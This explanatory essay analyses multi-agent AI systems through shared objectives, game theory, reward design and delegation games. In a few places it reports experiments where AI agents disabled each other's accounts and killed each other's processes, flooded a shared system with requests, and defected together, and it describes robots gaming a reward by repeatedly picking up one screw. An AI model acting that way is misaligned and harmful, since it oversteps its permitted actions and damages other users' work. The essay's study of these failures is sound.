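# One shared objective or a game: how to specify and analyse systems of several AI agents

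## Objectives, games and equilibrium, with a first example

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in one environment, where one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions based on the information it has. Many current agents run on large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes such a program an agent: the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Chess engines and self-driving cars run the same kind of loop. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

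Anyone who builds or regulates a system of several agents has to decide what counts as the system doing well and predict what it will do. One approach is to write down a scalar objective, a function that gives every outcome a single number, with higher numbers being better, and to treat the whole system as a means of raising that number. Another is to treat the agents as players with their own goals and work out where their choices settle. A third is to keep the single objective but set each agent's reward separately, so that agents pursuing their own rewards also serve the objective.

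The question is practical in 2026 because one user can already run a team of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its programming tool that lets a lead agent assign tasks and its teammates message one another. Agents of different users also share resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the example of several people's agents adding to one group cart at DoorDash, a food-delivery company.

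### Two agents on one cluster

Suppose two agents, A and B, run jobs overnight on the same cluster of computers. Each can either share, taking machines when it needs them and releasing them afterwards, or hoard, reserving as many machines as it can and leaving them idle between jobs. Each agent's payoff is the number of its own jobs it finishes by morning. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B shares | B hoards |
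|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hoards** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a game, meaning a situation with several agents in which each one's payoff depends on what the others do. If B shares, A finishes 3 jobs by sharing and 4 by hoarding. If B hoards, A finishes none by sharing and 1 by hoarding. So A finishes one more job by hoarding, whatever B does, and since the table treats the two agents alike, the same is true of B. Both therefore hoard and finish one job each, for a total of 2, when they could have finished 6 by both sharing.

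The pair of choices they end up with is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own alone. A strategy is a plan for what to do, which here is just a choice between sharing and hoarding. Let A(a, b) and B(a, b) be the two payoffs when A chooses a and B chooses b. The pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if A(a, b) ≥ A(a′, b) for every alternative a′ open to A, and B(a, b) ≥ B(a, b′) for every alternative b′ open to B. Of the four cells, only the one where both hoard is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. If both share, either agent gains by switching, from 3 to 4. If only one hoards, the other gains by hoarding too, from 0 to 1. Letting the agents choose at random adds no other equilibrium, because an agent that shares with any positive probability would do better to always hoard.

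Equilibrium rules out profitable moves by one agent acting alone, but it does not guarantee a good outcome for anybody. If the two agents could switch together, each would gain two jobs.

Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual hoarding is inefficient because mutual sharing is better for both agents. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two lopsided ones, where any change would leave the agent with 4 worse off. Efficiency is therefore a weaker requirement than the highest total, since an outcome with a total of 4 can be efficient even though 6 is available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes any inefficient outcome between agents whose goals partly overlap as conflict, so our two agents are in conflict when both hoard, even though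 neither has attacked the other.

This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasoning above holds B's choice fixed while A compares its options, and a well-known objection considers the case where A and B are two copies of one model. A might then reason that B will probably choose as A does, which leaves only two likely outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, so A should share. Hammond and colleagues trace this argument through several decades of decision theory and count it among the possible routes to cooperation between AI agents. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about a choice it does not cause, and the argument is sound only if it should.

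In practice, similar agents have not reliably cooperated. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a communication channel all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time. In a test closer to the cluster, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they launched background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to the agents' tendency to act alike. The cause in the table is different, because hoarding there is the better choice even for agents that have nothing in common. The two causes can work together.

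### Paying both agents the total

In a variant of this example, each agent is rewarded for the total number of jobs the two finish. The machines, choices and jobs stay the same.

| | B shares | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **A hoards** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

If B shares, A now receives 6 by sharing and 4 by hoarding. If B hoards, A receives 4 by sharing and 2 by hoarding. Sharing is better by 2 in either case, the same holds for B, and mutual sharing becomes the only equilibrium. (The cluster still finishes 6 jobs, not 12. Each agent's reward counts all of them, so adding the two rewards together would count every job twice.)

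The change works because each agent's payoff now includes the loss it causes the other. An agent that switches from sharing to hoarding finishes one more job itself, but the other agent finishes three fewer (0 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 4). Under the old payoffs, only the other agent bore that loss.

The second table is a common-payoff game, in which every agent receives the same payoff in every outcome. This condition is stricter than symmetry. The first table was symmetric, since A and B could swap names without changing anything, but the agents ranked the outcomes differently. A's favourite outcome, in which A hoards and B shares, was B's worst. Hammond and colleagues draw the same distinction between two agents who both want a prize that only one can win and two who win or lose it as a team. They add that people rarely meet the stricter condition, since even teammates care about who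 scores, whereas a designer can give several AI agents exactly the same goal.

A common payoff does not always make coordination this easy. Sharing was each agent's best reply to anything the other did, so neither had to predict the other's choice. Two drivers who want only to avoid a crash also have a common payoff, but each must still work out which side of the road the other will take.

### Yardstick, instruction, description

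The total number of jobs has now done three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

The total has been a way of judging outcomes. In both games, mutual sharing scores 6, each lopsided outcome 4 and mutual hoarding 2, whether or not the agents know about the total. Paliskara and colleagues used a similar measure in an experiment where several researchers each had an agent and all the agents drew on one computing budget. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. The experimenters scored each group by the value of the work it completed, as a fraction of the best achievable. The agents did not know those values and had only their own users' accounts of deadlines and consequences.

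The yardstick for comparing outcomes is also a choice. If we judge the outcomes of the cluster game by the worse-off agent's payoff instead of the total, the scores become 3 for mutual sharing, 0 for each lopsided outcome and 1 for mutual hoarding. Mutual sharing still ranks first, but mutual hoarding now ranks above the lopsided outcomes instead of below them. Adding the payoffs was easy only because both counted jobs. If they had measured how satisfied two people were, adding them would have required some argument that one person's unit is worth the same as the other's.

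In its second use, the total was what each agent was instructed to maximise. In the first game A's instruction was "finish your own jobs"; in the second it was "finish as many as possible between you". Even when every agent has the same instruction, a team can follow it well and still do badly by a yardstick that the instruction leaves out. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents build a news recommender to pick the 50 articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which fake news tended to get more views. They measured both the views and the share of misinformation among the picks. Across 12 tasks with tensions of this kind, teams on average did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on the ethical measure.

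The game tables also assume that each agent's instructions lead it to pursue the payoff in its cell, which may not be true of language models. Reid and colleagues list among their risk factors the gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running.

Lastly, an objective can describe what the system in fact does. "This system maximises the number of jobs finished" is true of the second game at equilibrium but false of the first, which settles on the lowest total in the table. Whether such a claim is true depends on where the agents' choices lead, not on what the designer intended. The first game instead maximises the number of agents that hoard. Switching to hoarding always raises the switching agent's payoff by one and the number of hoarders by one, so that number is a potential function, meaning a function whose change matches the payoff change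 of any single agent that switches. A system of agents can therefore behave as if it maximised a single function that nobody would want to maximise. The yardstick is still needed to measure how bad the behaviour is. In the first game, the best total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, a ratio known as the price of anarchy, is 6/2, or 3.

### Who owns the agents

Paying both agents the total was simple because the example did not specify who pays them, which depends on who the principals are.

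Where one principal owns all the agents, it can give them any instruction, including a common one. Hammond and colleagues suggest several reasons why a single owner would use more than one agent: parts of a task may have to happen separately and at the same time, one agent in charge of everything might face a problem too complex to solve, and a group can carry on when one member fails. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents.

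Cooperation is harder to secure when the agents have different principals, even if those principals could agree on a goal. Say that A works for one research group and B for another. Both groups prefer 3 jobs to 1, so both have reason to accept a deal under which their agents share. But the deal alone doesn't change the first table, and each agent still finishes an extra job by breaking the deal. The groups would also have to change what both agents are told to maximise, or have the cluster enforce the deal. Sometimes the principals' interests are so closely aligned that little of this is necessary. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two self-driving cars on one road stand to lose far more from a collision than either could gain from risky overtaking.

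Other principals cannot agree because they cannot reach one another, do not trust one another, or have mutually exclusive goals. Anthropic staged a case of mutually exclusive goals in which three agents each had to migrate the same software to a different programming language, and none knew at the outset that the others existed. They took one another for saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes, although some runs ended in a truce. In a situation like this, nobody can issue a common instruction. A regulator or outside researcher could still judge the result by a single objective, but would have to defend that choice of objective to people who want different things.

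Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers that look much like these situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept a framework of rules, or there is no central authority. Their tiers are based on common governance, but agents under common governance can still have different goals. For example, a company may govern every assistant its staff use, while the assistants have different employees as their principals and interfere with each other's work in shared calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues also warn that an organisation can misjudge which tier it is in. A firm that builds agents to deal with human customers may believe that it controls every agent in the system, but this is no longer true once a customer sends an agent instead.

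## The case for giving all the agents one objective

A company that owns every agent on its cluster and writes all their instructions has no obvious reason to give them separate goals. In the first cluster game, A hoarded because it counted only its own jobs. People who favour a single objective regard that as a mistake in the instructions, because the owner wanted jobs finished no matter which agent finished them. On this view, the designer should write down what the owner wants as one scalar objective, give it to every agent, and treat the rest as computation and engineering. The same objective is then used to instruct the agents and to judge the results. If the engineering is good enough, it also describes what the system does.

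### One owner makes one decision

The owner of the cluster makes a single choice for A and B together among the four cells of the table, and it wants the cell with the most jobs. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) applies the same reasoning to a model of tasks with many steps.

The model builds on the Markov decision process, the standard description of one agent acting repeatedly. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts. It then receives a reward, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The multi-agent version replaces the single action with a joint action (a list with one action for each agent). All the agents share one reward, so this is a common-payoff game played over many steps.

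Let s be the state, a = (a₁, …, aₙ) the joint action, R(s, a) the reward and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that state s′ comes next. Let γ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best value the team can achieve from state s is then

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A single agent's best value satisfies exactly the same equation, because it makes no difference to the mathematics that a has several parts. Whoever solves it obtains the best joint action for every state, and each agent carries out its own part. In this sense the team is one larger agent.

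A team treated as one large agent has a great many actions, though. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001) also treated the whole team as one large decision process, and made the calculation manageable by approximating the value function with a sum of simpler functions. How the problem and the approximation break into parts determines which agents should communicate, so the designer doesn't have to decide that in advance.

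Boutilier's model assumes that every agent observes the full state, so the agents can all work out the same plan without exchanging messages, unless several joint actions are equally good. The two drivers from the earlier example face this problem, because both keeping left is as good as both keeping right. Boutilier discusses two remedies, both applied one state at a time. The designer can impose a convention, or the agents can learn one.

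If the agents see different things, the equation's solution may require A to react to a queue that only B can see. V(s) is then an upper limit on what the team can achieve, and the agents may lack the information to reach it. The argument still gives a single owner a well-defined target, but treating the team as one agent is exact only when its members share everything relevant that they know.

### Writing an owner's goals as one number

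Besides getting jobs finished, most owners care about the electricity bill, the risk of an outage and which department waits longest. The next argument for a single objective is that any such mixture of aims can still be written as one number.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, this claim is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), arguing that reward maximisation could account for intelligence as a whole, including language and social skills. They expected social intelligence to arise when an agent treats the other agents as part of its environment. Their argument therefore supports giving each agent a scalar reward, but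 the case for giving every agent the same reward still depends on there being one owner.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. Their first four conditions are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

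- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the owner prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an owner who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an owner who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

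An owner's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a scalar objective, a utility function u that gives every history a number, such that the owner always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

A fifth condition is needed because agents usually receive their reward in instalments, one step at a time. A Markov reward is an instalment that depends only on the latest step. For such rewards to add up to the right total, Bowling and colleagues require that putting the same first step t in front of two histories X and Y multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

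u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) [u(X) − u(Y)].

Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if the value u of a history can be built up step by step as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is everything after it. Through γ(t), an early step can make later differences matter less, or not at all, but it cannot reverse them.

Some ordinary goals do involve a reversal. Suppose an owner wants two consecutive backups to go to different machines. If the first went to machine 1, the second should go to machine 2, and vice versa. No reward based only on the latest backup can express this. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks with the same structure and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. The problem is usually simple to fix by including the location of the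 first backup in the state, so that the reward can depend on it. When a goal violates the fifth condition, the solution is therefore more often to improve the memory than to add a second objective.

The theorem also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does, so the owner of a cluster could score histories that include every agent's actions. But it assumes a single set of preferences. When the agents have several principals, someone must first combine the principals' preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known result about how to do that.

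### Objections to a single number

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct reply to Silver and his co-authors. It argues that rewards should be vectors, with a separate component for each objective. *Reward is enough* had said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that maximising a weighted sum can never produce some reasonable compromises.

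Suppose, for example, that a cluster can run one of three schedules. The first finishes five jobs for the research department and none for sales, the second does the reverse, and the third finishes two for each. The third schedule is Pareto-efficient, because switching to either of the others leaves one department worse off. In a weighted sum with weight w on research and 1 − w on sales, the schedules score 5w, 5(1 − w) and 2. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores at least 2.5, so no weighting picks the third.

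A different scalar objective, the product of the two numbers, does pick it, because the three products are 0, 0 and 4. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums but not to other scalar objectives. Under the product, however, finishing one more job for sales adds as many points as the number of jobs research has finished. The reward for a step then depends on earlier steps, so the agent again needs a record of them.

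Goals with absolute priorities are harder to accommodate. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent some lexicographic orderings, in which any improvement on the first objective outweighs every improvement on the second. Suppose the owner's first priority is avoiding outages and the second is finishing jobs. If outcomes were certain and a night's work never exceeded 6 jobs, a penalty of 7 points for an outage would be enough. But when outcomes are uncertain, a one-in-a-million risk of an outage lowers the expected score by only 0.000007 points, so the agent will accept that risk to finish another job. A larger penalty reduces the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. Such a goal violates continuity. Few owners can really hold it, because it would require them never to switch the cluster on.

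Limits on averages are more common. Suppose the owner wants as many jobs as possible with at most one crash a night on average. A cautious plan finishes 4 jobs with 1 crash, and a fast plan finishes 6 jobs with 2 crashes. The fast plan breaks the limit, so the owner prefers the cautious one. If a coin toss decides whether the cluster runs at all, the cautious plan averages 2 jobs and half a crash, while the fast plan averages 3 jobs and one crash, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers the fast plan, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that constrained objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. One could equally conclude that the theorem leaves out a kind of instruction engineers often give.

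Completeness fails when someone cannot rank two outcomes at all, which is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that might not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must do without goals that contain incomparable or incommensurable values.

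Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical case for vectors. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its owner's priorities change, whereas one that has only seen the combined score has little information to help it adapt. Their own agent still chooses by maximising a measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs, so much of the disagreement is about what the agent should learn and remember. They also acknowledge a drawback for systems of several agents. Games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, whereas ordinary finite games always have one if agents may randomise.

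### Training together and acting apart

Even a good team reward is hard to learn from, because it shows that the team did well but not whose action helped. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) illustrates this credit assignment problem with two robots lifting a tabletop together, where it is unclear how much of the credit each should receive.

One established approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm can use information from every agent during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. This suits a single owner, who can pool all the logs in a laboratory even if the agents will later work with a poor connection or none.

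One way to do this is value decomposition, in which the algorithm learns to estimate the total reward that follows each joint action by combining smaller functions, one per agent. The second cluster game, where both agents receive the total, shows the simplest version, adding the functions together. If each agent's function gives 3 for sharing and 1 for hoarding, the sums are 6, 4, 4 and 2, exactly the totals in the table. Each agent can then choose its own higher-valued action, ignoring the other agent, and together they reach the best joint action.

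QMIX, a method that Su and colleagues name as an example, allows more than addition. A neural network combines the individual values Q₁, …, Qₙ into a joint estimate Q_tot, and it can use the full state while it learns how to combine them. The method imposes one restriction, known as monotonicity:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The combining network must never lower the joint estimate when one agent's value rises. So if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, no other joint action can have a higher estimate. The agents don't need the combining network after training, so the designer can discard it.

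Under monotonicity, no choice of individual values can reproduce the two drivers' joint reward if that reward is 1 when both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first driver's value for left is at least as high as its value for right. Then, when the second driver keeps right, monotonicity requires the estimate for left–right to be at least as high as the estimate for right–right, but the true rewards are 0 for left–right and 1 for right–right. If the first driver's value for right is higher, the same contradiction arises when the second driver keeps left.

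The restriction requires each agent's actions to keep the same order whatever the others do, and coordination problems are exactly the cases where the order changes. If one driver moves first and the other can see the move, the second driver's value can depend on it and the difficulty disappears. Otherwise the learned estimate must be wrong somewhere. The agents might still settle on a good pair of actions, but monotonicity alone no longer ensures it, since it only guarantees that they maximise the estimate. (Common-payoff teams can also fail for other reasons, such as getting stuck at a poor equilibrium.)

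The designer still has to decide what the reward should be. Su and colleagues imagine warehouse robots that learn to pick up and drop the same screw repeatedly because each pick-up earns points. They propose that designers describe the objective in words and have a language model write the reward function. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks and outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of them. But they concede that such advances mostly concern single agents and that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited. They also note that a phrase such as "agents should cooperate" can lead to very different reward functions. Someone therefore still has to check that the resulting reward measures what the owner wants.

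### Teams of language-model agents

The closest equivalent in 2026 of Boutilier's one larger agent is probably the agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it as a system in which a single orchestrator plans a task, creates subagents as the work proceeds, and combines their results. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, a language model, tools and a description of its part of the task, and the subagents can work in parallel. They needn't know the overall objective, provided the orchestrator pursues it and divides the work well.

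Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, trained such an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey by the independent researcher Zhang, calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration. Moonshot reported that the version in Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 raised these figures to 300 and 4,000. These figures describe the size of the swarm and don't show how much better a trained orchestrator performs than an untrained one. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement of whether either company trains its models to coordinate.

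Academic researchers have been adapting policy-gradient methods, which make an agent's actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. Several methods Zhang lists extend GRPO, a technique that compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. But if a whole team receives one score, all its members' actions become more likely or less likely together, so an agent that contributed nothing to a success is reinforced as much as the one that solved the problem. Zhang calls this credit diffusion.

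Researchers seem to have responded by adding other signals to the team's score. Zhang could classify the reward type for 51 of the 84 entries in his collection. Of those, 10 use a purely shared reward, 15 use a hybrid, and 7 reward the orchestration itself, for instance how well the orchestrator splits up the work. Zhang selected and labelled the entries himself and warns against reading the counts as figures for the whole field. Still, they suggest that one outcome score is often only part of the training signal, even where everyone agrees on the outcome. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

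A simpler arrangement trains one member of a team and leaves the other unchanged. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a system in which a search agent finds documents and a separate language model uses them to answer questions. Only the search agent learns, and its reward depends on how much its documents improve the other model's answers. After training on general questions, s3 answered 76.6% of a set of medical questions correctly, against 71.8% for Search-R1, an agent trained end to end. This shows that an agent can learn from a result another agent produces. But s3 wasn't used to compare a shared reward with separate rewards, so we can't conclude from this result which is better for a team whose members all learn.

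### The yardstick behind the criticism

Defenders of a single objective can also argue that people who prefer to study agents as players in a game seem to need a scalar objective too, because calling an equilibrium bad means comparing it with something better. The price of anarchy, for example, can't be calculated until someone chooses what to measure. In the first cluster game, it rises from 3 to 9 if we multiply the two agents' payoffs instead of adding them.

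We need a shared objective to measure the size of a loss, but not for every criticism of an outcome. Mutual hoarding is Pareto-inefficient, so we can reject it without comparing one agent's jobs with the other's. But Pareto efficiency cannot rank mutual hoarding against an outcome in which only one agent finishes any jobs. Choosing between those two requires a further standard, and anyone who has to make many such choices consistently will end up with something close to a scalar objective.

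Researchers can put off that choice by reporting several measures, as Shen and colleagues did for their news recommender. A company deciding whether to deploy the recommender would still have to weigh views against misinformation. But, like Paliskara and colleagues, it could use the resulting number to judge the system without making it the agents' objective.

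## The case for analysing the agents as players in a game

A common objective is only useful if somebody can give it to every agent. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Michael I. Jordan, 2025) starts from systems in which nobody can. Jordan compares emerging AI systems to markets, where many people and machines exchange data but withhold some of what they know because it is valuable. He writes that the goals of the people who take part are "to be understood and respected, not designed".

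Jordan still uses a single number to measure social welfare. But to predict what the system will do, the designer has to work out how participants with their own goals will respond to one another.

### Knowledge that more data does not reveal

Much of machine learning deals with uncertainty from having only a sample of the relevant data, which a larger sample reduces. Jordan contrasts this with information asymmetry, where another party knows something and may have a reason to conceal it. A larger sample does not usually reduce the uncertainty this causes.

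One of his examples is a marketplace that tests products before approving them for sale. Suppliers often know which of their products are good. Suppose the test passes every good product and 5% of poor ones. If suppliers submit 100 of each, 105 products pass and only 5 of those are poor. But suppliers profit from every poor product that passes. If submitting is free, they might submit 2,000 poor products, of which 100 would pass, and half of the approved products would then be poor even though the test is just as accurate as before. A better test would lower the 5%, but suppliers could respond by submitting even more poor products. The marketplace would do better to charge a submission fee high enough to make submitting poor products unprofitable on average.

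Jordan therefore describes the solutions economists look for as "equilibria rather than optima". The marketplace still picks the charge that suits it best, but to do so it has to predict how the suppliers, who are optimising something else, will respond to each possible charge. When one party moves first and anticipates the other's reply, the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### A market in personal data

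Jordan's fullest illustration has three layers. A user pays a platform for a service, such as access to credit, and the platform learns from the user's data and improves the service, so both gain. If the fees do not cover its costs, the platform may also sell the data to a third party, such as a market researcher. The platform and the data buyer gain from the sale, but the user loses privacy and gets nothing new, and so may leave. To prevent this, the platform can promise to add random noise to the data before selling it. More noise makes the platform more attractive to users but lowers the price buyers will pay.

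This example uses invented numbers to show how to find the outcome. Let q be the accuracy of the data sold, from 0 (pure noise) to 5 (no noise). The service is worth 3 to the user after fees, and the user loses q in privacy. The data is worth 2q to the buyer. The platform collects 2 in fees and spends 5 on providing the service.

The three payoffs add up to q, because the price of the data cancels out. A designer who maximised this total would choose q = 5. But the user's payoff would then be 3 − 5 = −2, so the user would leave and there would be no data to sell.

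To find what happens, we work backwards from the last decision. The buyer will pay up to 2q, so the platform charges 2q. Before that, the user joins only if q is at most 3. The platform foresees both responses and chooses q = 3, which earns it 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. The user and the buyer both get 0.

With one platform, we could have reached the same answer by maximising the total on condition that the user stays. This generally doesn't work with several platforms, because each one's best level of noise depends on what the others choose. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) solves a model with any number of platforms. The platforms first decide whether to offer a service and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. Fallah and colleagues also work backwards, looking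 for choices that form an equilibrium at every stage.

Competition has effects in this model that are hard to foresee without solving the game. A platform may add more noise than the user requires, even though this makes its data less valuable, because the extra privacy can persuade the user to drop its rivals. The platform then becomes the only seller and can charge more.

More platforms also help the buyer without necessarily helping the user. In the model, data from one platform partly substitutes for data from another. If data from one platform is worth 6 to the buyer and data from two is worth 8, each platform can charge only the 2 it adds, so the buyer keeps 4. A user who insists on some noise still ends up with nothing when the buyer values the data highly. Total welfare rises with the number of platforms, so a regulator who judged the market by total welfare would approve of adding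 platforms even though this may not help the user.

Regulation can backfire for similar reasons. If a regulator bans data sales in the example above, the platform loses 3 and closes, so the user still gets 0. If the regulator instead requires enough noise to keep q at 2, the platform stays open with a profit of 1, and the user gets 1. A platform that spent only 1 on its service would survive the ban, and its user would get 3. Fallah and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. A ban is best for the user only if every platform has low costs. When only some do, the user does better with a minimum level of noise, and better still if the regulator bans sales by low-cost platforms and imposes the minimum on the others.

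This kind of analysis needs a lot of information. Jordan notes that finding the equilibrium requires a utility function for each player, whereas the single-objective approach requires only one. The model also assumes that the platforms can predict exactly how much privacy loss the user will tolerate, though a user in a real market might conceal this.

### Four sources of loss in delegation

The participants in the data market make their own decisions. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study what happens when people, called principals, hand their decisions to AI agents. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same outcomes, one that the agents pursue and one that their principals care about.

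In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. These are the cars' own payoffs, which reflect speed and comfort:

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Things can go wrong for the passengers in four ways. A car may take the motorway although its passenger would prefer the view, which is a failure of alignment between agent and principal. It may also misjudge which route is best, which is a failure of individual capability. The two cars may have incompatible goals, such as each having the motorway to itself, which is a failure of alignment between agents. Or they may cause a jam because they cannot plan and communicate well enough, which is a failure of collective capability.

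Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each receive 3. If they tossed a coin to decide which car takes the motorway and which takes the beachfront, and kept to the result, each could expect 4.

Sourbut and colleagues score each source of loss, with 1 as the best score. Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's payoffs match its principal's, once both are on a common scale. Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to its best reply to the others. Collective alignment measures how closely each agent's payoffs match the group's. Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable average payoff. If both cars always made their best replies, settling for 3 would score 0 on collective capability and the coin toss would score 1.

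Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss L, which is the best average payoff the principals could have had minus the average they get:

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R.

- n is the number of principal–agent pairs, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of pair i, and m̂ᵢ is the size of that principal's stakes.
- W* is the best average the agents could achieve, and W₀ is their average at the worst Nash equilibrium.
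- W_ε is the lowest average they could reach if their replies fall short of the best by amounts ε. Individual capability is 1 − ε.
- CC is collective capability.
- K depends on how one measures the size of payoffs, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.
- R is a remainder. It is zero, for a suitable r, if all the agents have identical preferences or if the same conversion rate applies to every pair.

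If every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and always makes its best reply, the alignment term and W₀ − W_ε disappear, but r(1 − CC)(W* − W₀) + R remains. In the first cluster game, where A and B worked for different research groups, the best average was 3 jobs and the equilibrium average was 1. If the agents settle at that equilibrium, CC is 0. Each agent counts jobs as its principal does, so r is 1 and R is 0. The limit is then 2 jobs, which is exactly what each group loses.

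The loss can be much larger. Suppose each agent finishes 1,000 jobs if both share and one job if both hoard, but if only one hoards, it finishes 1,001 and the other finishes none. Each agent still does better by hoarding, whatever the other does, so both hoard and their principals get one job each instead of 1,000. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs, even with two perfectly controlled agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium.

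They also prove that the loss can be nearly total even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. In the traveller's dilemma, a classic example, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. If both name 100, either can gain by switching to 99, which gives it 101. The same incentive to undercut exists at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The two payoffs never differ by more than 4, yet the agents end up with 2 each when they could have had 100. A designer who gives agents nearly the same goal therefore cannot count on a nearly optimal result.

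Even perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee only that the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. The agents may maximise the total of their own payoffs, but if one agent measures its principal's gains on a larger scale than the others do, the total gives that principal extra weight.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied each of the four scores while holding the other three at 0.9, and the principals' average payoff rose with every score. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The theoretical limits became looser in larger games. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from observed behaviour, so a company could verify that its agent serves its customer well and still know little about how the agent will fare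 among others.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A designer cannot tell from a low average what to fix. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how much the agents' objectives overlap and whether we want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned from American conventions to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned from Indian conventions to move left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the result doesn't estimate how often such failures will happen on real roads. But it shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still block an ambulance that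 both are trying to let through.

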